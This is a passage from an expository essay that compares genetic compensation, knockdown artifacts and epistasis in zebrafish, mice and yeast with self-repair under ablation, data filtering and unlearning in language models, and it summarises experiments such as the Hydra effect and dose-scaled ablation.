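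The mutants might still have made some working protein, or the morpholino might have harmed embryos in a way unrelated to *egfl7*. To test both ideas, Rossi's team injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutant copy. A quarter of these offspring should have no mutant copy, half should have one and a quarter two. If the harm were unrelated to *egfl7*, the 32 embryos with damaged vessels should have shown the same proportions, or about 8, 16 and 8. Instead, 17 had no mutant copy, 12 had one and 3 had two. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 damaged embryos had two mutant copies.

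The mutants therefore resisted the knockdown. It should have harmed them if they still depended on leftover protein or if the dose was generally toxic. As Rossi and Kontarakis point out, the result also counts against redundancy, because normal embryos would have tolerated the knockdown if other genes could replace *egfl7* at their normal level of activity.

Rossi and colleagues then looked for what had changed in the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly from normal, and it was more than five times as abundant. RNA from three *emilin* genes had also risen in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos. Emilin proteins share an important segment with the Egfl7 protein, and injecting *emilin* RNA into knockdown embryos restored circulation in a significant proportion of them.

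That experiment showed that emilins can substitute for *egfl7*. A more direct way to show that a gene compensates is to take it away from the mutants. Researchers did this with zebrafish *bag3* mutants, which don't have the heart and muscle damage that knocking down *bag3* causes. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that the mutants make much more of a related protein, Bag2. Knocking down Bag2 did no visible harm to normal embryos but gave the *bag3* mutants severe heart and muscle defects.

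A mutant can look normal without compensation or a backup gene. *Met regulates endoderm migration in zebrafish* (2026) examined why embryos without the gene *hgfa* still moved one of their early tissues into place. The related gene *hgfb* was no more active than usual, which is evidence against compensation by that gene. Knocking down *hgfb* in the mutants made no difference, which is evidence against redundancy. The simplest remaining explanation is that this movement doesn't need either gene.

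### How a faulty RNA activates related genes

Utrophin rises because dystrophin's function is missing. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that the emilin response has a different trigger. When they gave *egfl7* mutants working *egfl7* RNA, the *emilin3a* gene stayed as active as before. Fish with only one mutant copy, which can still make the normal protein, also showed the response, though more weakly. Geneticists call this transcriptional adaptation, which El-Brolosy and Stainier define as a change in RNA levels caused by a mutation and not by the loss of the gene's function.

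The process begins when a mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene. The cell still copies the gene into RNA, but its quality-control machinery detects the early stop and destroys the RNA through nonsense-mediated decay. El-Brolosy's team proposes that some of the proteins involved in this decay then move into the nucleus, where RNA fragments may guide them to genes with similar sequences. There they would recruit other proteins that chemically mark the packaging around the DNA, and the marked genes would become more active. If one of those genes makes a protein that can stand in for the missing one, the mutant may look healthy.

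The evidence for the first half of this model is strong. Mutants whose faulty RNA escaped destruction did not adapt, and neither did fish in which the researchers had disabled *upf1*, a gene that the decay process needs. Injecting unstable RNA into normal embryos activated related genes, but not when the researchers added a sequence that protects the RNA from breakdown. In three kinds of mutant mouse cell, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21 percent of other genes.

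The events in the nucleus are less certain. The team found more of the expected marks at the activated genes, and more WDR5, a protein from the complex that makes those marks. The explanation of how the cell finds the right genes is still only a proposal.

If decaying RNA is the trigger, a mutant that makes no RNA from the gene shouldn't adapt. El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted whole genes, or the sequences that switch them on, and expression of the related genes usually stayed normal. Fish without any of *egfl7* had a weaker *emilin* response than the earlier mutants, and their blood vessels were clearly abnormal. This is another reason to prefer deleting a whole gene, besides ensuring that no function remains.

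The *egfl7* result has the same kind of complication that misled the caspase researchers. The gene also encodes a small regulatory RNA, miR-126b, so deleting the whole gene presumably removes that RNA too. In mice, Kuhnert and colleagues (2008) had traced vascular defects from changes at this gene to the related miR-126. But the same pattern appeared with three other genes, *hbegfa*, *vegfaa* and *alcama*. Zebrafish that made no RNA from one of these genes had defects that were milder or absent in mutants whose RNA decayed.

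Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) published a rival account in the same issue of *Nature*. They too traced the response to RNA with an early stop and to the complex that marks the DNA's packaging. In their model, however, the faulty RNA itself helps activate the related genes, with the help of a protein called Upf3a, so it must escape destruction long enough to do so.

Later work found a more complicated pattern. In *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared three mutations of the worm gene *clh-1*. Two create an early stop. One of these doubled the activity of a related gene, *clh-4*, while the other halved it and reduced the activity of *clh-2* by more than two thirds. The third mutation removes part of *clh-1* without creating an early stop, and it did not change the activity of either related gene. Worms with the third mutation averaged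 106 offspring, compared with 205 and 261 for the other two mutants and 250 for normal worms.

All three mutants responded about equally poorly to a touch on the nose. Compensation had apparently protected fertility but not the sense of touch. The third mutation might have produced a harmful protein, but knocking down *clh-1* in normal worms also reduced their number of offspring and changed their body shape, without altering the related genes. A gene's pleiotropy can therefore look narrower than it is, because compensation may repair only some of the affected traits. A study of only the mutant with extra *clh-4* would have found the touch defect but missed the gene's effect on body shape.

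Not all compensation in mutants depends on RNA decay. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR to damage a gene that helps shape mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. The injected embryos had defective motor neurons. Their descendants had the mutation in every cell, yet they developed normally and resisted a morpholino against the same gene. The level of mutant RNA had not noticeably declined, so RNA decay was unlikely to have triggered the compensation. The team couldn't rule out that breeding had favoured fish with helpful variants of other genes. That would resemble the second mutations in yeast deletion strains, where an inherited change rather than a cellular response reduces the harm.

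Compensation can also depend on the stage of development, so a measurement at a single stage could miss it. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) found transcriptional adaptation in human cells that were starting to become neurons, but not at a later stage. The review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024) describes the reverse in some zebrafish, where older fish showed the response and younger ones did not.

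### When the knockdown is at fault

The *egfl7* study appeared during a dispute about whether morpholinos could be trusted. Kok, Shin and colleagues had mutated more than 20 zebrafish genes for *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (2015), and few of the mutations caused defects in embryos. Mutants for ten of the genes lacked the effects that earlier morpholino studies had reported. According to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, about 80 percent of the morpholino phenotypes did not appear in the Kok team's mutants.

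Off-target damage would explain such a mismatch without any compensation. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) concluded this about their own earlier work. They had reported defects after knocking down *pak4*, and had supported the finding with a standard control, adding working RNA to repair the damage. When they disabled the gene itself, the fish were normal and fertile. They concluded that the knockdown had produced a "pseudophenotype", and that even strong controls can fail to expose one.

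The *egfl7* morpholino can also have nonspecific effects. At the dose they used, Rossi and colleagues saw no significant rise in p53, a stress-response gene often used to detect morpholino damage, but they saw a clear rise at two and four times that dose. A knockdown reagent that is specific at one dose can therefore be misleading at another. The *phenotype summary* in the zebrafish database ZFIN lists a 2019 experiment by Lai and colleagues in which the same morpholino raised p53 and several other stress-related genes.

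For *egfl7*, compensation is still the better explanation of the mismatch. The mutants resisted the low dose, and a second knockdown method, which uses a disabled Cas9 to stop the cell from copying the gene into RNA, also damaged the blood vessels. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for most other mismatches. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes in yeast, plants and animals for which mutants looked healthier than knockdowns, but they could name a likely compensating gene for only two. The 80 percent figure therefore measures disagreement between the methods, and we can't tell from it how often either explanation is right.

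Unlearning results can be ambiguous in a similar way. If one removal method harms medical knowledge and another spares it, the first may have caused unrelated damage, or the second may have let the model compensate for the loss. Comparing the two medical scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The Hydra effect

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts sometimes restore much of the lost output. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example of this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a larger model, a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They named it after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

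They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond to the change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of an input they might need.

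Two changes in the later layers accounted for the difference. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. For example, if a layer had added 2 to a logit, removing it would typically lower the logit by only about 0.6.

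Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout can't be a general explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break a component by accident and so favour networks that still work when this happens. They remained puzzled that the model seemed to use some of its weights to compensate for damage that would never occur in normal use.

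*Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda the most systematic study of self-repair up to that point. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If removing a component makes the stream 10 percent smaller, dividing by the new size makes every remaining contribution about 11 percent larger. The preferred token can therefore regain some of its lead even if no other component has changed its output.

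Rushing and Nanda attributed another part of self-repair to a small number of late MLP neurons that oppose the signal from an earlier attention head. When the head is removed, these neurons have less signal to oppose, so their output weakens. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that compensates in a similar way. It suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. If an ablation makes that token less likely, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the drop without anything having to detect the damage.

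### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that most of what looks like repair is the release of this kind of opposition. An ordinary ablation can't easily show whether this is true, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. A backup that switches on after the loss and a component that always responds in proportion to the signal could give the same two measurements. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the signal in steps.

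The researchers asked four chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried more than half of the signal that separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

They then put every possible change to a core neuron on a single scale. Let *a* be the neuron's activation on a statement and *a′* its activation on the partner, with the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

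λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At −1, it has the value it would normally have for the opposite statement. At 0, it is midway between those two values and carries no information about which statement is in the input.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6), or −2, which is twice as far from neutral as a full reversal. On the false statement, the same zero gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(6 − 2), or +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its average usually brings the dose closer to 0, but the dose still varies from pair to pair and can be large when the two activations are close together. A researcher who runs an ordinary ablation therefore doesn't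 choose the dose, because it depends on the data.

To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, the researchers replaced its activation with the value it had on the partner statement, with the core's signal adjusted by the same dose. They recorded how much the lead of the right verdict shrank. A positive contribution means that the component supported the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposed it. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions closely followed a straight line:

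E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly that contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict less as the core supports it more, while one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

The following invented counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5.

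| Dose | Core neuron | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |
| 0.5 | Signal halved | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |
| 0 | Signal removed | 0.5 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |

A researcher who measured the counterweight only at doses of 1 and 0 would see it change from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that it had taken over from the missing neuron, even though neither *own* nor γ has changed. Measuring at a dose of 0.5 helps distinguish the two explanations, because a backup that responded only to a serious loss might still be at −1.0 there, while the counterweight is already halfway to 0.5.

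The real components behaved much more like the counterweight. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was at most 9 percent of the range of a component's contribution. Of the 81 later directions they tested, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Components whose input weights lined up with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, so the researchers could partly predict the size of the slope from the weights alone. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 percent of the apparent repair that they checked.

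Another test ran GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. A head can be a counterweight if its support for the right answer grows when the main heads' signal weakens, even if it already supports that answer in the intact model, as the backup name movers do.

This is good evidence that much self-repair needs no special mechanism. It also partly answers McGrath's puzzle, because a counterweight affects the output whenever the model runs, not only after a loss. The experiments don't explain why training produces so many counterweights.

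The claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Thirteen of the directions had no reliable slope, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't fit. The response levelled off beyond a full reversal, so the straight line no longer applied there.

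Even within its range, the equation needed different values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single value, its predictions failed for Mistral, one of the four models. A straight line also doesn't rule out every backup. Some components might respond in proportion to small changes on this task but behave more like switches on another, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues, where a backup has no effect until the main component is weak enough.

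It helps to measure side effects at more than one strength of ablation. If ablating a neuron changes an unrelated ability, part of the change may come from other components whose effects the neuron had been offsetting. A side effect that grows steadily as the neuron's signal is reduced would suggest a connection already present in the intact model, while one that appears only under extreme ablation could be an artifact of unusual activations.

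### Release and rewiring

Transcriptional adaptation is a poor analogy for a neural network's self-repair within a single run. After a mutation, a fish's cells make more of certain proteins, and the fish develops differently as a result. A network with frozen weights can't adapt like this, and it has nothing like the decaying RNA that triggers the response in fish even when the normal protein is present.

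The network's response to ablation is more like the feedback loop in mice without *Rpl22*, where the missing protein had been repressing a related gene. The repression existed before the mutation, and removing it was enough to produce the response. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest using a knockdown to recognise such loops, since reducing the protein weakens the repression even if the gene is intact. In human cells, for example, both mutating and knocking down the gene *RBL2* raise the level of a related protein, RBL1. Ablation resembles a knockdown more than a mutation, so it makes sense that it would reveal existing repression rather than an adaptation. The parallel isn't exact, because the cell still has to make the additional protein, while the network's response is complete by the end of the run.

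Further training can produce real compensation, as it did when Meyes and colleagues retrained a damaged image classifier. Unlearning algorithms often include such training on a retain set, which rewards the model for finding new ways to do whatever the removal disrupted. If medical knowledge survives the unlearning of virology, the model may have stored the two separately, or it may have rebuilt the medical knowledge during unlearning.

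One way to tell release from rewiring is to put the missing part back. In a frozen network, restoring an ablated head returns every later activation to its old value. If a researcher instead trains the other weights while the head is off, the rest of the model may learn to supply the missing signal. When the head is switched back on, that signal may arrive twice, and the model may become overconfident or make new mistakes. When El-Brolosy and colleagues ran a similar test by giving mutant fish working *egfl7* RNA, the compensating gene stayed active.

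## Knowledge never learned and knowledge removed later

Zebrafish with a mutant *egfl7* gene had all of development to compensate for the mutation. Geneticists can also let an animal grow up with a working gene and delete it afterwards. If the late deletion has different effects from a lifelong one, either the gene has different functions at different ages or the lifelong mutant adjusted to the gene's absence while growing. Researchers can make the same comparison between a language model that never learned a subject and one that learned it and then had it removed.

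### Deleting a gene in a grown mouse

A conditional knockout deletes a gene in a chosen tissue, at a chosen age, or both. The standard tool for making one is Cre-lox. Cre is an enzyme that recognises a sequence of 34 DNA letters called loxP. Researchers breed mice with a loxP site on either side of an essential part of the target gene. The gene works normally until Cre cuts out the DNA between the sites. To delete the gene in one tissue, researchers put Cre under the control of a promoter that is active only there. To choose the age, they can use a version of Cre that stays inactive until the mouse receives the drug tamoxifen.

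The method is most useful when animals that lack a gene from conception die too early to study. Mouse embryos without the gene *Scl* make no blood and die about ten days after conception, so researchers can't use them to learn what the gene does in adults. In 2003 Hanna Mikkola, Stuart Orkin and colleagues deleted *Scl* in adult mice. The blood stem cells kept renewing themselves and producing white blood cells, but red cells and the cells that make platelets no longer developed properly. Embryos need *Scl* to form blood stem cells, but adults don't need it to maintain them.

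Adult blood-forming cells can survive without the gene *Scl* partly because a related gene, *Lyl1*, serves as a backup. In 2009 Souroullas and colleagues deleted *Scl* in adult mice that also lacked *Lyl1*, and the blood-forming cells quickly died.

Deleting a gene late sometimes does more harm than deleting it from the start. The tumour suppressor gene *Rb* helps stop cells from dividing. Cells that have never had it can still stop dividing, partly because a related protein, p107, does some of the same work. In 2003 Sage, Jacks and colleagues deleted *Rb* in resting cells that had always had it, and the cells started dividing again. The lifelong knockout had hidden part of what the gene normally does.

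Conditional knockouts also have artifacts. Cre can damage DNA elsewhere in the genome, tamoxifen is a hormone drug with its own effects, and some cells may escape the deletion. Geneticists therefore give the same drug to mice that have Cre but no loxP sites. If those mice also fall ill, the missing gene isn't the cause.

### Language models that never learned a subject

Developers make the equivalent of a lifelong knockout by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text that could bear on biological weapons. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a short final stage a classifier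 checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The hazardous biology questions are those from the WMDP set that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and guessing would score 25 on them. PIQA tests physical common sense, LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag measures how well it picks a plausible continuation.

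| Training data | Hazardous biology | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |

The only visible loss is 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter. The weak filter seems to have improved the score on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from novels, by seven points. Not knowing about pathogens is unlikely to explain that gain, so either the replacement documents helped or two training runs can differ by that much anyway. With one model per filter, a gain or loss of a point or two is too small to attribute to the filtering.

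O'Brien and colleagues report that scores on the exam's high-school and college biology questions did not drop notably either. They left virology out of that measure because its questions overlap too much with the hazardous ones. But introductory virology is where Zephyr-7B did much worse after unlearning, so these scores can't show whether that loss was avoidable.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on a model they call only "medium" in size. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and topped up the training set so that the filtered and original models saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a third of the original model's lead over guessing. They found no significant drop in chemistry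 and biology, code, prose or MMLU as a whole, though the mathematics results were noisy. The original model scored less than nine points above chance, so the filter had little knowledge to remove and perhaps little chance of damaging other abilities. When they filtered more aggressively, performance dropped mainly in chemistry and biology.

### When the filter removes too much

Filtering training data can cause off-target damage, as unlearning can, because it may remove harmless text along with the target. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this damage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical content, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical tokens within each document.

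The largest models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not change their scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. In models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of the token and document filters and compared models that were equally bad at medicine. Those trained with the token filter were better at biology. Part of the loss in biology from document filtering is therefore an intervention artifact, even though the model never learned medicine and nobody edited its weights.

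Another side effect appeared only after further training. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A model whose earlier training text had a blank marker in place of each medical token refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

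Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They report a compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 7 percent means the altered model has the same loss as an ordinary model with 93 percent of the training. A negative penalty means the altered model is better than an ordinary model with the same training.

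| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter: biology articles only | 95–96 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter: related articles as well | 95–96 | 67 | −15 |
| Masked training, then deletion | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The weak filter's 7 percent is probably the best available estimate of what a model loses in neighbouring subjects by not reading about biology. It may be too low, since articles on medicine still contain some biology, and Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to cause a larger loss. Most of the strict filter's 67 percent arose because the model also never read the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model improved on general topics under both filters because it spent the saved training time on them.

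### Deleting a prepared compartment

The last row of the table comes from selective gradient masking, this time with the weights reserved for biology deleted after training. This model had barely learned biology before the deletion, when its compute penalty on the subject was already 85 percent, so the deletion only superficially resembles a conditional knockout. With a looser version of the masking, the penalty was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after, which is much closer to learning a subject and then losing it.

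The deletion harmed neighbouring subjects far more than the weak filter did, but it also removed more biology, including some that the model had learned from articles on medicine. This extra removal may account for part of the 38 percent, so the difference doesn't mean that late removal is worse in itself.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering, deletion and ordinary unlearning in one experiment. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP layer for every subject a developer might want to remove. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology text always updated the virology modules, but updated the rest of the network only half of the time. Deleting a subject's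 modules after training removes that subject from the model.

The model with deleted modules did about as well on general text as models trained from scratch without those subjects, and about as badly on the subjects themselves. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. By contrast, MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model as uncertain as possible on the text it should forget, raised the loss on the removed subjects, but training on about half a million tokens per subject mostly undid this.

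Removing knowledge late doesn't have to cause general damage if training has prepared the model for it. Here, the other weights learned to work mostly without the modules. An ordinary model hasn't been prepared this way, and its knowledge of medicine may depend heavily on its knowledge of virology. The measure of general ability was also coarse, since an average over web pages, code and papers would barely change if the model lost only medical knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

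### Reading the difference

Suppose a developer trains one model without virology, removes virology from another that has learned it, and tests both on medicine. If only the second model does badly, lacking virology is not enough to cause the damage. Dolgova and Stich make a similar comparison with retrained image classifiers.

Virology and medicine may still share structure in the ordinary model. The model trained without virology may have learned about infection from medical texts alone, while the ordinary model used one structure for both subjects. Unlearning virology would then remove structure that medicine also uses. Something similar happened with the *Rb* cells, where losing the gene late revealed a real function for which cells that never had the gene had compensated in another way.

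If instead only the filtered model is bad at medicine, virology texts may help a model learn medicine but not be needed afterwards, much as an embryo needs *Scl* to make stem cells. The filter may also simply have removed some medical texts.

The comparison only works if both models lack the knowledge to the same degree, and similar test scores don't guarantee that. When Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology, one that had unlearned it with RMU returned to normal after 50 steps, while the filtered models needed 325 to 350. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine, where their largest RMU model recovered with one-thirteenth of the text needed by the model trained with the blank markers. An unlearned model often still has much of the knowledge, so the side effects of unlearning can't all come from lacking that knowledge.

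A better control is to run the unlearning algorithm on a model that never learned the subject, which is like giving Cre to a mouse without loxP sites. Any new damage must then come from something other than the loss of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did this, although for a different reason. They applied circuit breaking, which trains a model to turn its activations on harmful texts away from their original direction, to filtered and unfiltered models. They then asked 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each with a passage that contained the answer. Before circuit breaking, the filtered models did well, so they could still read about a subject they knew little about. Afterward, both kinds of model did badly.

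The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject to lose, so circuit breaking must have disrupted how they processed texts about it. A developer may welcome that, because it also stops the model from using dangerous material it finds online. But the failure is not evidence that knowing the facts and reading about them depend on the same part of the network.

### Whether unlearning can reproduce a retrained model

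An unlearned model achieves retrain equivalence if its predictions match those of a model retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that "local" algorithms, which use only gradients from the forget set, can't guarantee this. Local algorithms include gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set.

The difficulty is that developers train models in stages, and the order of the stages leaves a trace. Two models that have seen the same data in different orders will have slightly different weights. Yu and colleagues studied what happens to this difference in a linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. In the simplest case, the forget set is a single example, a vector of length 1. If the two models' predictions for it differ by d₀ at the start, then after t steps of gradient ascent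 they differ by

dₜ = (1 + 2η)ᵗ d₀

where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, the gap grows by a tenth at each step. It is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. Predictions for other examples drift apart as well, to the extent that those examples point in the same direction as the forgotten one. Both models have the same retrained model as their target, so sooner or later at least one of them must miss it.

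A linear model is much simpler than a transformer, and the theorem applies only after enough steps, so Yu and colleagues also tested five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each on four sets of material: general instructions, the fictional authors from TOFU, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three kept their order. Each model then unlearned the refusals.

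The models diverged within a few steps, and the side effects depended on the order of learning. For the largest models, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percent. Some of this variation arose because the models also forgot by different amounts, usually forgetting most slowly when they had learned the refusals last. But at least one pair in the paper was well matched. Two versions of Llama-3.2-1B both scored 1.47 for forgetting under SimNPO, though one had learned the refusals second and the other third. The change in mathematics was −0.22 for the first and +0.04 for the second, on a scale where zero means no change.

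The order of training also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for the same prompts, in each of the six possible orders. They then made it unlearn one of the unsafe answers. The other unsafe answer also became much less likely in two of the orders, but not in the other four. The two answers meant the same thing every time, so their similarity in meaning can't explain why the forgetting spread in only some of the models.

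These results don't rule out retrain equivalence for algorithms that also train on a retain set, as RMU does, or for models whose training prepared them for later removal. But they complicate the study of side effects. If the same algorithm and forget set damage mathematics in one model but not in its twin, the damage can't be evidence of a fixed connection between refusals and mathematics, though it may still be good evidence about the particular model.

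### How the wording of the training text matters

Even the way a text presents a fact affects what else a model loses when that fact is removed. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts about fictional people in different wordings, then compared how well the models could forget some of the facts and keep the others. They used gradient ascent and a second method, which trains a copy of the model too heavily on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

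In their first experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the number of wordings from which a model learned each fact. A fact was harder to remove cleanly if the model had learned it from three paraphrases instead of one sentence. When only the facts to be kept had paraphrases, removal became easier. When all the facts had them, the trade-off between forgetting and keeping improved overall. Wu and colleagues had expected this last result if varied wording leads a model to store knowledge in a more orderly way, but they didn't measure how the knowledge was stored.

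The other experiments placed several facts in one passage. A short biography might give a man's birthplace, job, wife and children. Removing just one of these facts was much harder than removing all of them. Giving each fact its own sentence helped, even though the sentences were still next to each other.

These comparisons all used the same facts, so subject matter can't explain the differences. Two facts may be hard to separate because they are related, or only because they appeared in the same sentence in training. The second case resembles the two caspase genes, which stayed together in the knockout mice only because they are near each other on the chromosome. An encyclopedia article that covers both vaccines and dangerous viruses could link the two subjects in this way, and a developer who later removed the model's knowledge of the viruses would also remove some of its knowledge of vaccines.

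Wu and colleagues worked with models that had learned the facts in a brief round of extra training. A model's original training repeats a well-known fact in thousands of contexts, which may weaken the influence of any one passage. For a fact that appears in only a few documents, the effect could be about as strong as in their experiments.

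## Epistasis, or when the effects of two removals do not add up

The harm a removal does can depend on the order in which a model learned its material and on what else is missing. For example, the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small matter much more once the main ones are gone. Geneticists call this second kind of dependence epistasis, or genetic interaction. When it is strong, measuring two removals separately isn't enough to predict their combined effect.

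### Masking and departures from expectation

The British geneticist William Bateson introduced the word "epistatic" in the early 1900s for a gene variant that hides the effect of another gene. In Labrador retrievers, for example, one gene determines whether dark pigment is black or brown. A mutation in a second gene keeps dark pigment out of the coat, so the dog is yellow regardless of the first gene. The masking applies only to the coat, and the dog's nose can still be black or brown.

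In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher gave epistasis a broader, numerical meaning that covers any departure from the sum of two genes' separate effects. Masking is one such departure. Another occurs when two mutations are each harmless alone but fatal together, although neither hides the other.

Large experiments on microbes mostly use a version of Fisher's sense. They measure fitness, W, often as a mutant strain's growth rate divided by that of the wild type. As Mani, St.Onge and colleagues explain in *Defining genetic interaction* (2008), the interaction, ε, is the double mutant's actual fitness minus the fitness one would expect if the two mutations had nothing to do with each other. A common choice is to multiply the fitnesses of the single mutants:

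ε = W_xy − W_x · W_y

Suppose mutation x reduces fitness to 0.8 and mutation y reduces it to 0.7. The expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.56.

| Double mutant's fitness | ε | Type of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | None |
| 0.30 | −0.26 | Negative: more harm than expected |
| 0 | −0.56 | Synthetic lethal: the cell dies |
| 0.70 | +0.14 | Positive: less harm than expected |

In the last row, x does no further harm to a cell that already has y, which is masking in Bateson's sense. The interaction is called positive even though this double mutant still grows worse than a normal cell.

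Synthetic lethality is the extreme case of negative epistasis, in which a cell can survive either of two mutations alone but not both together. Cancer researchers look for such pairs because a tumour may already lack one of the two genes. A drug that blocks the other could then kill the tumour's cells and spare healthy ones.

The sign of an interaction gives a clue to how the genes are related. The review *Chemical Genetics* explains that a negative interaction may arise when two redundant genes work in parallel pathways, because the cell can function with either gene but is impaired when it loses both. A positive interaction often arises when the genes work in the same pathway. Once one mutation has disabled the pathway, breaking another step does little further harm.

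### The yeast interaction map

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, made about 23 million double mutants of baker's yeast. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so roughly 4 percent of the double mutants clearly differed from expectation. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions and 65 positive ones.

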